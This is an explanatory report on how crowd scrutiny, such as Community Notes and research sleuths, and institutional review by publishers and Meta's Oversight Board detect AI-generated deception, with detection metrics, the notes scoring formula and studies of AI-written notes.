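# Crowd scrutiny and institutional review as ways of catching AI-generated deception

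## Checking before publication and checking after it

Synthetic deception is AI-generated content that someone presents as something it is not, such as a generated picture offered as a photograph, a chatbot's comment posted as a person's opinion, or an invented study submitted as research. Two kinds of check can catch it. In institutional review, an accountable body such as a journal, publisher or news desk examines the content, normally before publication. In crowd scrutiny, unappointed readers, volunteers and amateur investigators examine it, normally after publication.

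Both practices are much older than generative AI, which has made the items being checked far easier to produce. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) says that the expertise and time needed to write a plausible scientific paper used to work as a rough filter. Ma argues that AI has weakened this filter without making it comparably easier to check whether a paper's claims hold. An author writes a paper once, but each reviewer or reader who wants to verify it has to do the checking again. Ma's argument is about science, but much of it would apply to news pictures and novels too.

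### Made by AI, and misleading

Whether AI made an item and whether the item misleads are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, point out that an AI-made animation can teach medicine accurately, while a person can fabricate a harmful lie without AI. Someone can also dismiss a real recording by calling it AI-made. They discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the name of an invented writer, Jianwei Xun. Colamedici produced parts of it with the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude and worked their passages into his own until, he said, nobody could clearly tell who had written what. Experts and critics missed the AI's role, but one reader, Gino Tocchetti, noticed it. The false name on the cover misled readers, but neither that nor the use of AI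 makes the book's arguments wrong.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which explain disclosure duties that have applied in the European Union since 2 August 2026, use a similar distinction. Authenticity concerns an item's source and how it was made, while truthfulness concerns whether what it depicts is correct. A realistic AI image, recording or video counts as a "deep fake" if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whatever its maker intended. An AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, since it has no potential to mislead.

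Fact-checkers often seem able to show that a video is false without being able to show what made it. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 articles in which the British charity Full Fact had checked a claim and considered the possibility that AI was involved. They judged 94 of the claims substantively false or misleading and the other 18 narrowly inaccurate. Full Fact had been much less sure about the origin of the material. It stated unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 cases, used "almost certainly" or a close equivalent in 13, and used weaker words or gave no view in the remaining 66. The sample came mostly from a keyword search of one organisation's website, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

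A check needs separate scores for whether an item is misleading and whether AI made it. A forum that rightly calls a video misleading but wrongly calls it AI-made has got one answer right and one wrong. AI detectors, software that estimates whether AI made a text, image or video, address only the item's origin. So does provenance, the record of where an item came from and how it changed.

### How an institution checks

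*Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (STM, 2026), which the publishers' trade association commissioned, describes how academic publishers check papers, based on conversations with 18 specialists at 13 organisations. Software first examines a new manuscript's references, text, images and metadata, along with the authors' email addresses and identity numbers, and looks for signs of coordination between submissions. Staff then decide whether a flag indicates a real problem. While outside experts review the paper, the publisher monitors the reviews for attempts at manipulation. After an editor decides to accept the paper, but before the authors are told, staff may check that the reviews were substantive and look at what changed in revision. After publication, the publisher handles complaints.

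Before publication, a publisher can refuse a paper. It can also ask for things that readers never see, such as proof of an author's identity or evidence of how the authors did the work. These checks take a lot of work. Some large publishers now employ more than 100 people on research integrity, and STM's interviewees worried that too many false alarms would create an unsustainable workload. The STM report, which is an account by publishers of their own practice, describes the procedures well but gives little idea of how often they fail.

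Newspapers and book publishers run a shorter version, centred on an editor. How thorough it must be is now a legal question in the EU, where AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label unless people have reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means having the authority to approve, alter or reject the text, and using it in practice. A spell-check, an automated review, a quick sign-off or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not qualify. The Commission's examples of failure include a self-published AI-generated book on climate change, sold online without review by anyone competent. Because readers of a properly reviewed text need not be told that AI wrote it, they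 depend entirely on the review having been real.

### How a crowd checks

Nobody assigns the work in crowd scrutiny. A reader notices a distorted hand or a reference that can't be traced and mentions it in a comment thread, and others join in to agree, object or look for more. Sleuths regularly search published research for errors and fraud, and post what they find on blogs or on PubPeer, a website for comments on papers. Open-source investigators also do this kind of work regularly, verifying events from public material such as videos, maps and satellite images.

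Readers who check an item after publication can use only the item itself and whatever else is public. They cannot demand an author's drafts or a photographer's original file. But there are many of them, they have no deadline, and one of them may know the place or the subject better than any editor. They can comment, rate and complain, and some platforms have built this into the product. In Community Notes, used on X and later on Meta's platforms, users write and rate short corrections. A note appears under a post only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, a method called bridging. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Community Notes* that such systems add text to a post and leave the post itself in place.

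### Measuring a check

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of fakes that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake. The first two rates describe the check itself, but precision also depends on how common fakes are among the items it examines.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are fake, and that a check catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine items. It flags 80 fakes. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine items. Of 575 flagged items, then, only 80 are fake, and precision is about 14%: six accusations in seven are wrong. If the false positive rate falls to 0.5%, the wrong flags drop to about 50 and precision rises to about 62%, although the check catches not one fake more. In general, with p for the share of fakes among all items, D for the detection rate and F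 for the false positive rate,

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a test of software for spotting AI-made images, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), applied this formula to two detectors.

When 1% of images are fake, one of the two detection systems has a precision of 0.57. The other, which combines several detectors, has a precision of 0.13 because its false positive rate is more than nine times as high.

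Precision, the share of flagged items that are actually fake, depends just as much on how common fakes are among the items checked. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its precision is about 16% when 1% of essays are AI-written and 95% when half are. A forum where people post pictures they already suspect probably sees a higher share of fakes than a journal that screens every submission, so their precision is hard to compare directly.

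A detector's false positive rate on a benchmark is also a poor guide to its rate on other text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human text on a benchmark, but found higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

A check that requires stronger evidence accuses fewer innocent people but misses more fakes. Schnell shows that no detector can avoid this trade-off if some texts could have come from either a human or an AI. If human and AI texts are equally common, the smallest average error any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are, from 0 when they produce the same texts equally often to 1 when no text could come from both. As AI writing approaches human writing, TV falls and the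 best possible detector gets closer to random guessing. This limit applies to detectors that have only the text. Someone who can question the author, or find the street where a video was supposedly filmed, has more evidence.

Two further measures are coverage and delay. Coverage is the share of all items, or of all known fakes, that a check examines. A check that examines a quarter of all fakes and catches 80% of those catches 20% overall. Delay is the time from publication to the first flag, to a visible warning or to a correction. These can be months apart, so a figure for delay means little without its end point.

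### Cases that leave no record

Institutions rarely publicize the deception they stop, and journals reject fabricated papers privately. In *Assessment of the Prevalence of Integrity Issues in Submitted Manuscripts*, Pattinson and Prater say this is part of the reason nobody knows how common serious breaches are. They could count cases that outsiders cannot because they worked for Research Square, which checks manuscripts for publishers. Of 2,892 manuscripts submitted to two life-science journals, 161 had flaws that put the article's veracity in doubt, including suspected fabrication. The count covers all kinds of misconduct, whether or not AI was involved, and results differed between the two journals.

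STM (2026) reports a larger count. Its Integrity Hub, a shared screening service, handles 200,000 papers a month for more than 50 publishers. About 1,000 of them, or one in 200, go no further because they are suspected of coming from paper mills, businesses that sell manufactured manuscripts. If nearly all submissions are genuine, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.5%, which is respectable. But STM gives no error rates, and the total doesn't show how many mill papers got through. The organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS (2026) were unusually open in announcing that they would reject 178 position papers, 18.4% of those submitted, under their policy on AI use.

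Data on crowd scrutiny leave out the deceptions that the crowd misses. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) counted a misleading post on X as AI-made only if a Community Note that raters had found helpful referred to AI. That is a sensible way to find examples, but it excludes fakes that no volunteer noticed and fakes whose notes did not win enough support. Lloyd and colleagues put the share of proposed notes that never appear at about 90%.

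Even a forum devoted to spotting AI-generated media often lacks confirmed answers. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether images and videos are AI-made. For posts that invite a guess, the forum relies on submitters to give the true answer in reply to an automated message, and only about 37% reply. Those who do may be the ones most confident in their material. Commenters can also read earlier comments before judging, so agreement among ten of them may be weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

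Publicly known cases distort the comparison between crowd scrutiny and institutional review. The fakes an institution catches stay private while the ones it misses become scandals, which makes it look worse than it is. Its wrongful rejections also stay private, which makes it look better than it is. A crowd gets credit for each fake it finds and no blame for those it never noticed, though its false accusations are public. In fields where institutions review work before publication, the crowd mostly sees work that has already passed, so the obvious fakes may be gone.

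### Finding a fake and correcting it

Detecting a fake means recognising it, while correcting it means changing what readers see, for example by adding a warning, removing a post, retracting a paper or withdrawing a book. Before publication, the two happen at almost the same time, because an editor who recognises a fake can refuse it. Once a fake is published, correction may come long after detection.

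In research publishing, sleuths often find the problems and publishers have the power to correct them. According to STM, some publishers monitor PubPeer and treat even an anonymous comment as an allegation worth investigating. A clear case of plagiarism may take weeks to resolve, while a dispute that involves several authors or a parallel university inquiry can take months or years. In the meantime, law and privacy limit what the publisher may disclose. Sleuths complain about the pace, and publishers respond that a public accusation can damage an author who is later cleared; both complaints seem fair.

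On social media, the platform has the power to remove content. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the EU database in which platforms must give reasons for restricting content. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million statements in the synthetic media category. About 130 million concerned removals and only 1.4 million concerned labels, and in 98% of cases the platform had acted on its own initiative. Sekwenz warns that the database counts statements rather than separate items, and does not establish that a platform restricted something because it was synthetic. The totals suggest that formal reports from users prompt very little of this enforcement, but they do not show how many fakes circulate.

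The eight cases below are Community Notes, the AI programs that now write some of those notes, footage from the 2026 Iran war, an experiment with AI comments on Reddit, invented references in peer-reviewed papers, AI-written papers sent to peer review, public criticism of research on PubPeer and in the open reviews of the ICLR conference, and the novel *Shy Girl*. They cover images, video, comments, papers and books. Institutions or crowds caught some of the fakes and missed others.

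## Community Notes: how volunteers flag AI-made images and video

Community Notes is the best-documented form of crowd scrutiny because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that scores them. Researchers can therefore count the notes that failed as well as the ones that readers saw. It began in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, and its scoring program now handles about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

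### From proposal to display

To join, an X user needs an account at least six months old and a verified phone number. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how new contributors start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. To keep that right, they need other contributors to rate most of their notes as helpful. Since July 2025 AI programs have been able to propose notes too, though people still rate them.

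A contributor who doubts a picture writes a short note explaining what is wrong with it, often with a link to a source. The note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and only other contributors see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Once it has at least five ratings, the scoring program can change its status to "helpful" or "not helpful", or leave it unchanged. X recalculates the scores every hour. A note that qualifies as helpful goes through a short preview period and then appears under the post for everyone. New ratings can still remove it, or bring it back, until X locks its status two weeks after the note was written.

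Contributors can also write a note arguing that a post needs no correction. X never displays these notes under the post, but contributors use them to oppose each other's warnings, so the page where they work often looks like an argument.

### The scoring formula

Bridging depends on knowing which raters usually disagree, but the program never asks contributors for their politics. It infers their points of view from how they have rated other notes, using a formula that Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out in its current form:

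predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The global average, μ, reflects how readily contributors approve notes in general. The rater term, i_u, is higher for people who approve most notes. The viewpoint factors, f_u for the rater and f_n for the note, are positions on a single scale from negative to positive. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note term, i_n, is the remaining approval, which neither contributors' general readiness to approve notes nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

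The program picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, and it penalises large values to avoid drawing strong conclusions from little evidence. The penalty on μ, i_u and i_n (0.15) is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors (0.03), so when a shared viewpoint can explain approval of a note, the program tends to attribute the approval to the viewpoint rather than to the note itself.

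X displays a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, the viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks, such as a minimum lead of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The 0.40 threshold comes from the original paper on the system, *Birdwatch* (2022), which classed notes scoring −0.08 or lower as "not helpful" and left those in between undecided. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

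An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose raters fall into two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, all are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Partisan note | Note approved by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Camp +1 | 80 of 80 say helpful | 40 of 50 say helpful |
| Camp −1 | 0 of 20 say helpful | 35 of 50 say helpful |
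| Total approval | 80% | 75% |
| Viewpoint factor f_n | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Note term i_n, before the penalty | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For the partisan note, the formula has to predict 1 in one camp and 0 in the other. Solving 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0 gives i_n = 0.20 and f_n = 0.50, so the note fails both tests despite its 80% approval. The other note has fewer approvals but a better score, because its predictions of 0.8 and 0.7 give i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.05.

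The penalty then lowers the score, and it lowers it more when there are few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings of zero. With k real ratings, and r̄ as the average approval left over once generosity and viewpoint are taken out,

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97).

For the note approved by both sides, this gives 0.45 × 100 / 108.97, or about 0.41, which is just enough to qualify. With 50 ratings in the same proportions, the note would score 0.38, and X would keep it waiting until it had 72. A note approved by every rater in both camps would need only 12.

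Laprevotte points out that an extra approval can lower a note's score if the formula already predicted most of it. Suppose a very generous rater from camp +1, with a rater term of 0.4, approves the second note. Subtracting what the formula predicted leaves only 0.25 of that approval. This is less than the note's current score, so the score drops slightly.

The model identifies a divide among raters from their past ratings and measures agreement across it, not whether a note is true. The theory is that people who usually disagree are unlikely to make the same mistake. That seems reasonable for a picture with a six-fingered hand, which looks wrong to everybody, but less so when a fake is good enough to fool both sides or when one side badly wants it to be real.

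### Why most notes stay unresolved

Of the roughly 1.8 million notes that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues downloaded from X in July 2025, 88.5% still needed more ratings before they could be classed as helpful or unhelpful. X displayed fewer than the remaining 11.5%, because some of those had been rated unhelpful.

Notes wait partly because their writers disagree about whether a post is misleading, which Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found in 69% of posts with more than one note. But many notes wait only because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte reran the main scoring model and found about 530,000 waiting notes that passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About 179,000 of them, a third, would pass that too if future ratings resembled the ones they already had. Most of these are unlikely to get the ratings they need, since among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no rating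 that counted after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published about 36,000 notes that X did not. Raters drawn from the general pool of contributors scored these about as highly as the notes that only X's system had published. The rule would also have missed about a quarter of the notes X published. Notes that both systems chose would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the rule, a modest gain when the usual delay is many hours.

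Notes that X displays often disappear later. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 437,396 notes from the system's worldwide launch to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10%), but 13,202 of those later disappeared, so only about 7% of all notes reached readers and stayed up. Once a note appears, it receives a surge of ratings, higher from people who usually agree with its writer and lower from people who usually disagree. Notes on posts about politics or health, or by influential authors, were more likely to disappear. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters could work together to suppress a helpful note.

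### What 150,000 noted images and videos show

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of notes on visual fakes. It introduces CONVEX, a dataset drawn from notes written between January 2021 and January 2026 that called a post misleading. Searching those notes for words such as "photo" or "footage" and retrieving the posts left 66,135 pairs of notes and posts about images and 86,131 about videos. The study sorts the pairs into three categories: miscaptioned (real pictures with a false description), edited, and AI-generated.

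There were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used weak supervision. They matched keywords in the note, such as "AI-generated" or "photoshopped", and had an AI model, Gemma 3, classify the same item from the post, the picture and the note. When the two labels differed, they ran the model again with the keyword label included and used the majority label. To test the labels, they examined 600 pairs themselves, 100 for each category of image and of video. They agreed with the label for 91% of the AI-generated images and 87% of the AI-generated videos.

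An error rate of 13% among AI videos is tolerable for describing broad patterns, but errors in the largest category may matter more. About 65,000 video pairs are labelled miscaptioned, with 91% agreement, so about 5,900 probably belong in other categories. If half of those were AI-made, nearly 3,000 AI videos would be missing from the AI category, which contains 11,000 videos, some of them mislabelled.

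Human judgement doesn't settle whether a post contains AI content either. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* had three trained assistants decide this for 400 posts, which they read together with their notes. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low, given that the assistants could see the note writers' answers.

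Most of the deceptive images and videos that volunteers caught were miscaptioned, not AI-generated. In CONVEX, 60% of the image pairs and 76% of the video pairs were miscaptioned, while 16% and 13% were AI-generated. The AI-generated share has grown, with jumps in volume around the release of popular image and video generators.

AI-made content got its first note later and did better after that, as the figures for posts that received at least one note show:

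| | AI-made video | Miscaptioned video | AI-made images | Miscaptioned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from post to first proposed note | 11.3 hours | 9.1 hours | 11.7 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Posts on which some note reached a verdict | 36% | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| Notes rated helpful | 81% | 71% | 69% | 67% |

This delay is the time from the post to the first proposed note, which only contributors can see. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that successful notes of all kinds took a median of 6.2 more hours to be rated helpful. Adding the medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a visible warning under an AI video would typically appear about 17 hours after the post, if at all.

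Chrysidis and colleagues count a decision of "not helpful" as consensus, so a verdict does not always mean a visible warning. The 81% must refer to notes that reached a verdict, since 64% of the AI-video posts had no such note. Multiplying the share of posts with a verdict by the share of verdicts that were "helpful" gives a rough estimate of how often a noted post ended up with a visible warning, about 29% for AI videos and 21% for miscaptioned ones. For images the figures are nearly the same, about 21% and 19%, and edited images did as well as AI-made ones. The advantage of AI-made content is therefore mostly limited to video.

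Chrysidis and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. AI output may still contain visible flaws that raters on both sides can check for themselves, whereas showing that a real clip comes from another year or country requires finding the original. Contributors also cite software as evidence, sometimes linking to a reply in which a chatbot such as Grok judges the picture fake, although the study found that such tools catch a shrinking share of newer AI images. Both explanations fit the figures, but the study tested neither. If visible flaws are the main reason, raters should find it harder to agree as generators improve.

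AI-made posts were also over-represented among the posts that spread furthest. The researchers added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, called the top 1% each month viral, and divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts. A score above 1 means that a category goes viral more often than average. AI-made images scored 1.56 and AI-made videos 1.25, compared with 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos. People tended to like the AI posts without replying or reposting, which may help explain why the first note took longer to appear, since fewer people were arguing about them.

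### What the CONVEX figures leave out

CONVEX contains no independent record of whether the pictures were fake, so it can't provide a detection rate or false positive rate. If contributors on both sides wrongly agreed that a genuine video was AI-made, the mistake would appear in the study as a success for the crowd. The 81% measures how easily raters agree about AI videos.

The dataset also leaves out fakes that nobody wrote a note on. The median of 11.3 hours would be longer, possibly much longer, if it counted fakes that went unnoticed for weeks or forever. Posts that users had deleted are missing too, as are posts from accounts that X had suspended. Some of these were probably the clearest fakes, and some users may have deleted their posts in response to a note.

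The virality figures compare AI-made posts with other noted posts. Contributors are more likely to see an AI picture that spreads widely than one that reaches a few hundred people. If they miss little-seen AI pictures more often than little-seen miscaptioned photographs, part of the apparent virality of AI-made posts comes from which posts contributors noticed.

### Volunteers and professional fact-checkers

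Research has found the crowd fairly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the displayed notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In experiments, small groups with a balance of political views have come close to professional fact-checkers when rating claims. Earlier comparisons found that when note writers and fact-checkers judged the same post, they agreed far more often than they disagreed. None of these results is specifically about AI images, and displayed notes are the selected tenth that passed the scoring.

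How Community Notes compare with professional fact-checks on speed depends on which average is used. During the 2022 American midterm elections, professional fact-checks appeared a median of four days after a misleading story first surfaced, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a mean of 65.7 hours, or 2.7 days, between a post and its first helpful note, and considered the two delays comparable. Their median was 15.3 hours. A small number of very late notes raises the mean, so the typical successful note is much quicker than the typical fact-check. But few notes succeed, and their delay is measured from a single post, while the fact-checkers' delay was measured from the story's first appearance anywhere.

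Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that contributors favor posts from large, influential accounts more than professional fact-checkers do. Both groups show partisan patterns in what they check, though it remains unclear how much of that is bias and how much reflects who posts falsehoods. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of notes refer to at least one fact-checking source, so a platform that stops paying for professional checks may also leave its volunteers with fewer sources.

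According to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 10% of contributors wrote 58% of the notes, and 1% wrote 28%. This concentration had eased since late 2023, but Community Notes still depends heavily on a few thousand enthusiasts, and no one assigns them to the fakes that nobody has picked up.

### Effects on spread and on belief

Laprevotte cites studies in which visible notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. However, Chrysidis and colleagues report that engagement with misleading posts across the whole platform did not drop significantly after the system launched. This is probably because a post has usually received about 80% of its total engagement by the time a note appears. Halving the remaining 20% would reduce the total by about 10%, and only for the minority of posts whose notes are displayed.

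*No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a note changes what people believe about an AI image, using a representative sample of 1,018 people from the Dutch population. The researchers used Grok, X's image generator, to make pictures for false claims. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, such as the Frisian Islands under water, and five were hostile to refugees, such as tents in a public park. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded pictures that test viewers found too obviously fake or too convincing.

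Each participant saw one post with one of three warnings, or with none. All three warnings said that the photo was made with AI and the claim was misleading, but each had a different source: an AI label, independent fact-checkers, or readers who had added context. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how credible the photo was and how strongly they believed that the event had happened.

Across both topics, none of the warnings had a statistically significant effect. Average belief in the false claim was 3.07 without a warning, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note. Belief was lower with all three warnings, and credibility followed the same order, so the result is better read as a small effect that the experiment could not distinguish from chance than as proof of no effect.

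Weikmann and colleagues found that community notes had an effect on immigration images. Among the 516 people who saw these images, a note lowered belief in the claim from 3.31 to 2.56, a significant difference of small to medium size. It also reduced the picture's credibility, more so among people with strong views against immigration and among those with little trust in fact-checkers. Both groups may have distrusted a correction from other users less than one from an institution. The study found nothing comparable for climate images.

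This is encouraging for notes, with some reservations. The immigration result comes from half of the sample, split into four groups, and the note did not significantly outperform the other two warnings. Participants were also much worse at remembering the warning's source when it came from readers than when it came from fact-checkers, which makes it harder to attribute the result to who wrote the warning. Everyone in the experiment saw the note at the same time as the picture, whereas readers on X often don't.

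### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, starting from X's published algorithm. By September 2026 it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is 0.036 notes per contributor, and that none of the figures shows whether the notes work. According to Laprevotte, Meta has said that it publishes 6% of proposed notes.

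In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Mantzarlis, a journalist at the digital deception publication Indicator, looked for notes on the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% of the X posts that the bureau had debunked. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

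Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both claims are compatible with the 3% figure. The posts AFP chose are only one sample of what is false on Instagram, and many have nothing to do with AI, so contributors may be working on other posts. But professionals had thought these posts worth debunking, and the evidence was already published, yet volunteers got a note displayed on only about one in 33.

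*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) shows more clearly what contributors do instead. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November 2026, the month before the midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks. He had to gather the notes from a data feed behind Meta's website, because Meta publishes only a selection from the previous day. Meta does not release rejected notes or ratings, so outsiders can't repeat on Facebook the studies they have done on X.

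In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, intending to replace professional fact-checking there too. Its Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to keep both (*Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### An institutional route: the Oversight Board's ruling

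The same Board also hears individual cases, and one shows how an institution handles an AI video that is already online. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic clip of a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The sound did not quite match her face. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes what followed.

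Two people reported the video to Meta. One was the councillor, who had better evidence than any volunteer or detector could have had because she knew she had never said the words. Meta's systems did not prioritize the reports highly enough for human review. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed the post. The other person then took the case to the Oversight Board. Meta examined the video only when the Board raised it, and concluded that the clip broke no rule and did not even merit an AI label.

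According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), the Board selected the case on 21 May 2026, closed public comments on 4 June and published its decision on 17 September, 17 weeks after selection and about ten months after the post. By then the video and its album had received just over 5,000 views. Since few people saw the clip, the Board presumably chose the case for the questions it raised about many others.

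The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. A note could not have removed it, and Meta's notes were not yet available in Britain. A majority based the removal on hate speech, holding that the clip accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. The majority said it would not have ordered removal for misinformation alone, and that the right remedy for the deception would have been a label marking the clip as "High Risk" AI content.

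Some members disagreed with each step. One minority thought the clip attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. Another would have used a milder label. A third would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice. All of them accepted that the video was probably AI-made but disagreed about what Meta should do with it. Community Notes contributors don't face that question because they can only add a note.

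## When AI writes the notes

On 2 September 2025 X admitted the first AI program to Community Notes as an official writer. AI writers may propose notes but may not rate them, Analytics India Magazine reported when X announced the scheme. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes that the public saw each day in autumn 2025. By May 2026 eight accounts were writing half, according to reporting listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*.

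### Admission, quotas and the feed of flagged posts

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can enrol an AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion then scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

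Few programs fail this test. Of 65 accounts that began it, 32 went on to submit notes for rating and only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. The rest gave up or never used their admission. The daily quota is much stricter, and it depends on a hit rate, usually calculated over 14 days:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes.

The hit rate excludes pending notes with fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer can submit 50 notes a day with a hit rate of 10%, 200 with 15%, and the maximum of 500 with 20%. On comparable notes, human contributors average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, and the difference between the two gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit five notes a day.

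AI writers choose from feeds of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed holds about 430 posts a day, each with several formal requests. The largest holds about 24,000 and includes any post with at least one informal signal. Waiting for more signals makes a feed more selective but slower. The median post was ten hours old in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest. New writers see only the smallest feed until they have built up a record, so they usually get to posts late.

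### One AI writer, from search to note

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer, published its code and ran it on X for three months. The program collects a post's text and date, any quoted post, and its images or video thumbnails. Grok then searches the web and X for evidence. Li and Bakker instruct it to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and for signs of how the author and the audience treat the post, which should help it recognise satire.

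A second model, GPT-5-mini, read the results and decided whether to write anything. It skipped 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead people and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it drafted notes that had to pass checks on their links, length and ClaimOpinion score. The program never looked at existing notes on a post, so it could not copy a volunteer's answer.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

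Between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026, the program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labels AI notes, so the raters knew which ones AI had written.

X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. The successful human notes also took less time to go from submission to a "helpful" rating, a median of 5.9 hours against 7.4. But people could start earlier, because the program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. Human notes also received more ratings, a median of 51 against 22 for AI notes, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference chance could easily explain.

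The individual ratings favoured the AI. Li and Bakker sorted raters by the viewpoint that X's formula infers from their past ratings, and calculated the average share of "helpful" ratings per note:

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between notes, the AI's advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The smaller figure may matter more, since a note needs support from both sides. The advantage also looks modest when the same person rated both kinds of note on one post. The two got equal ratings in 71% of those comparisons, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

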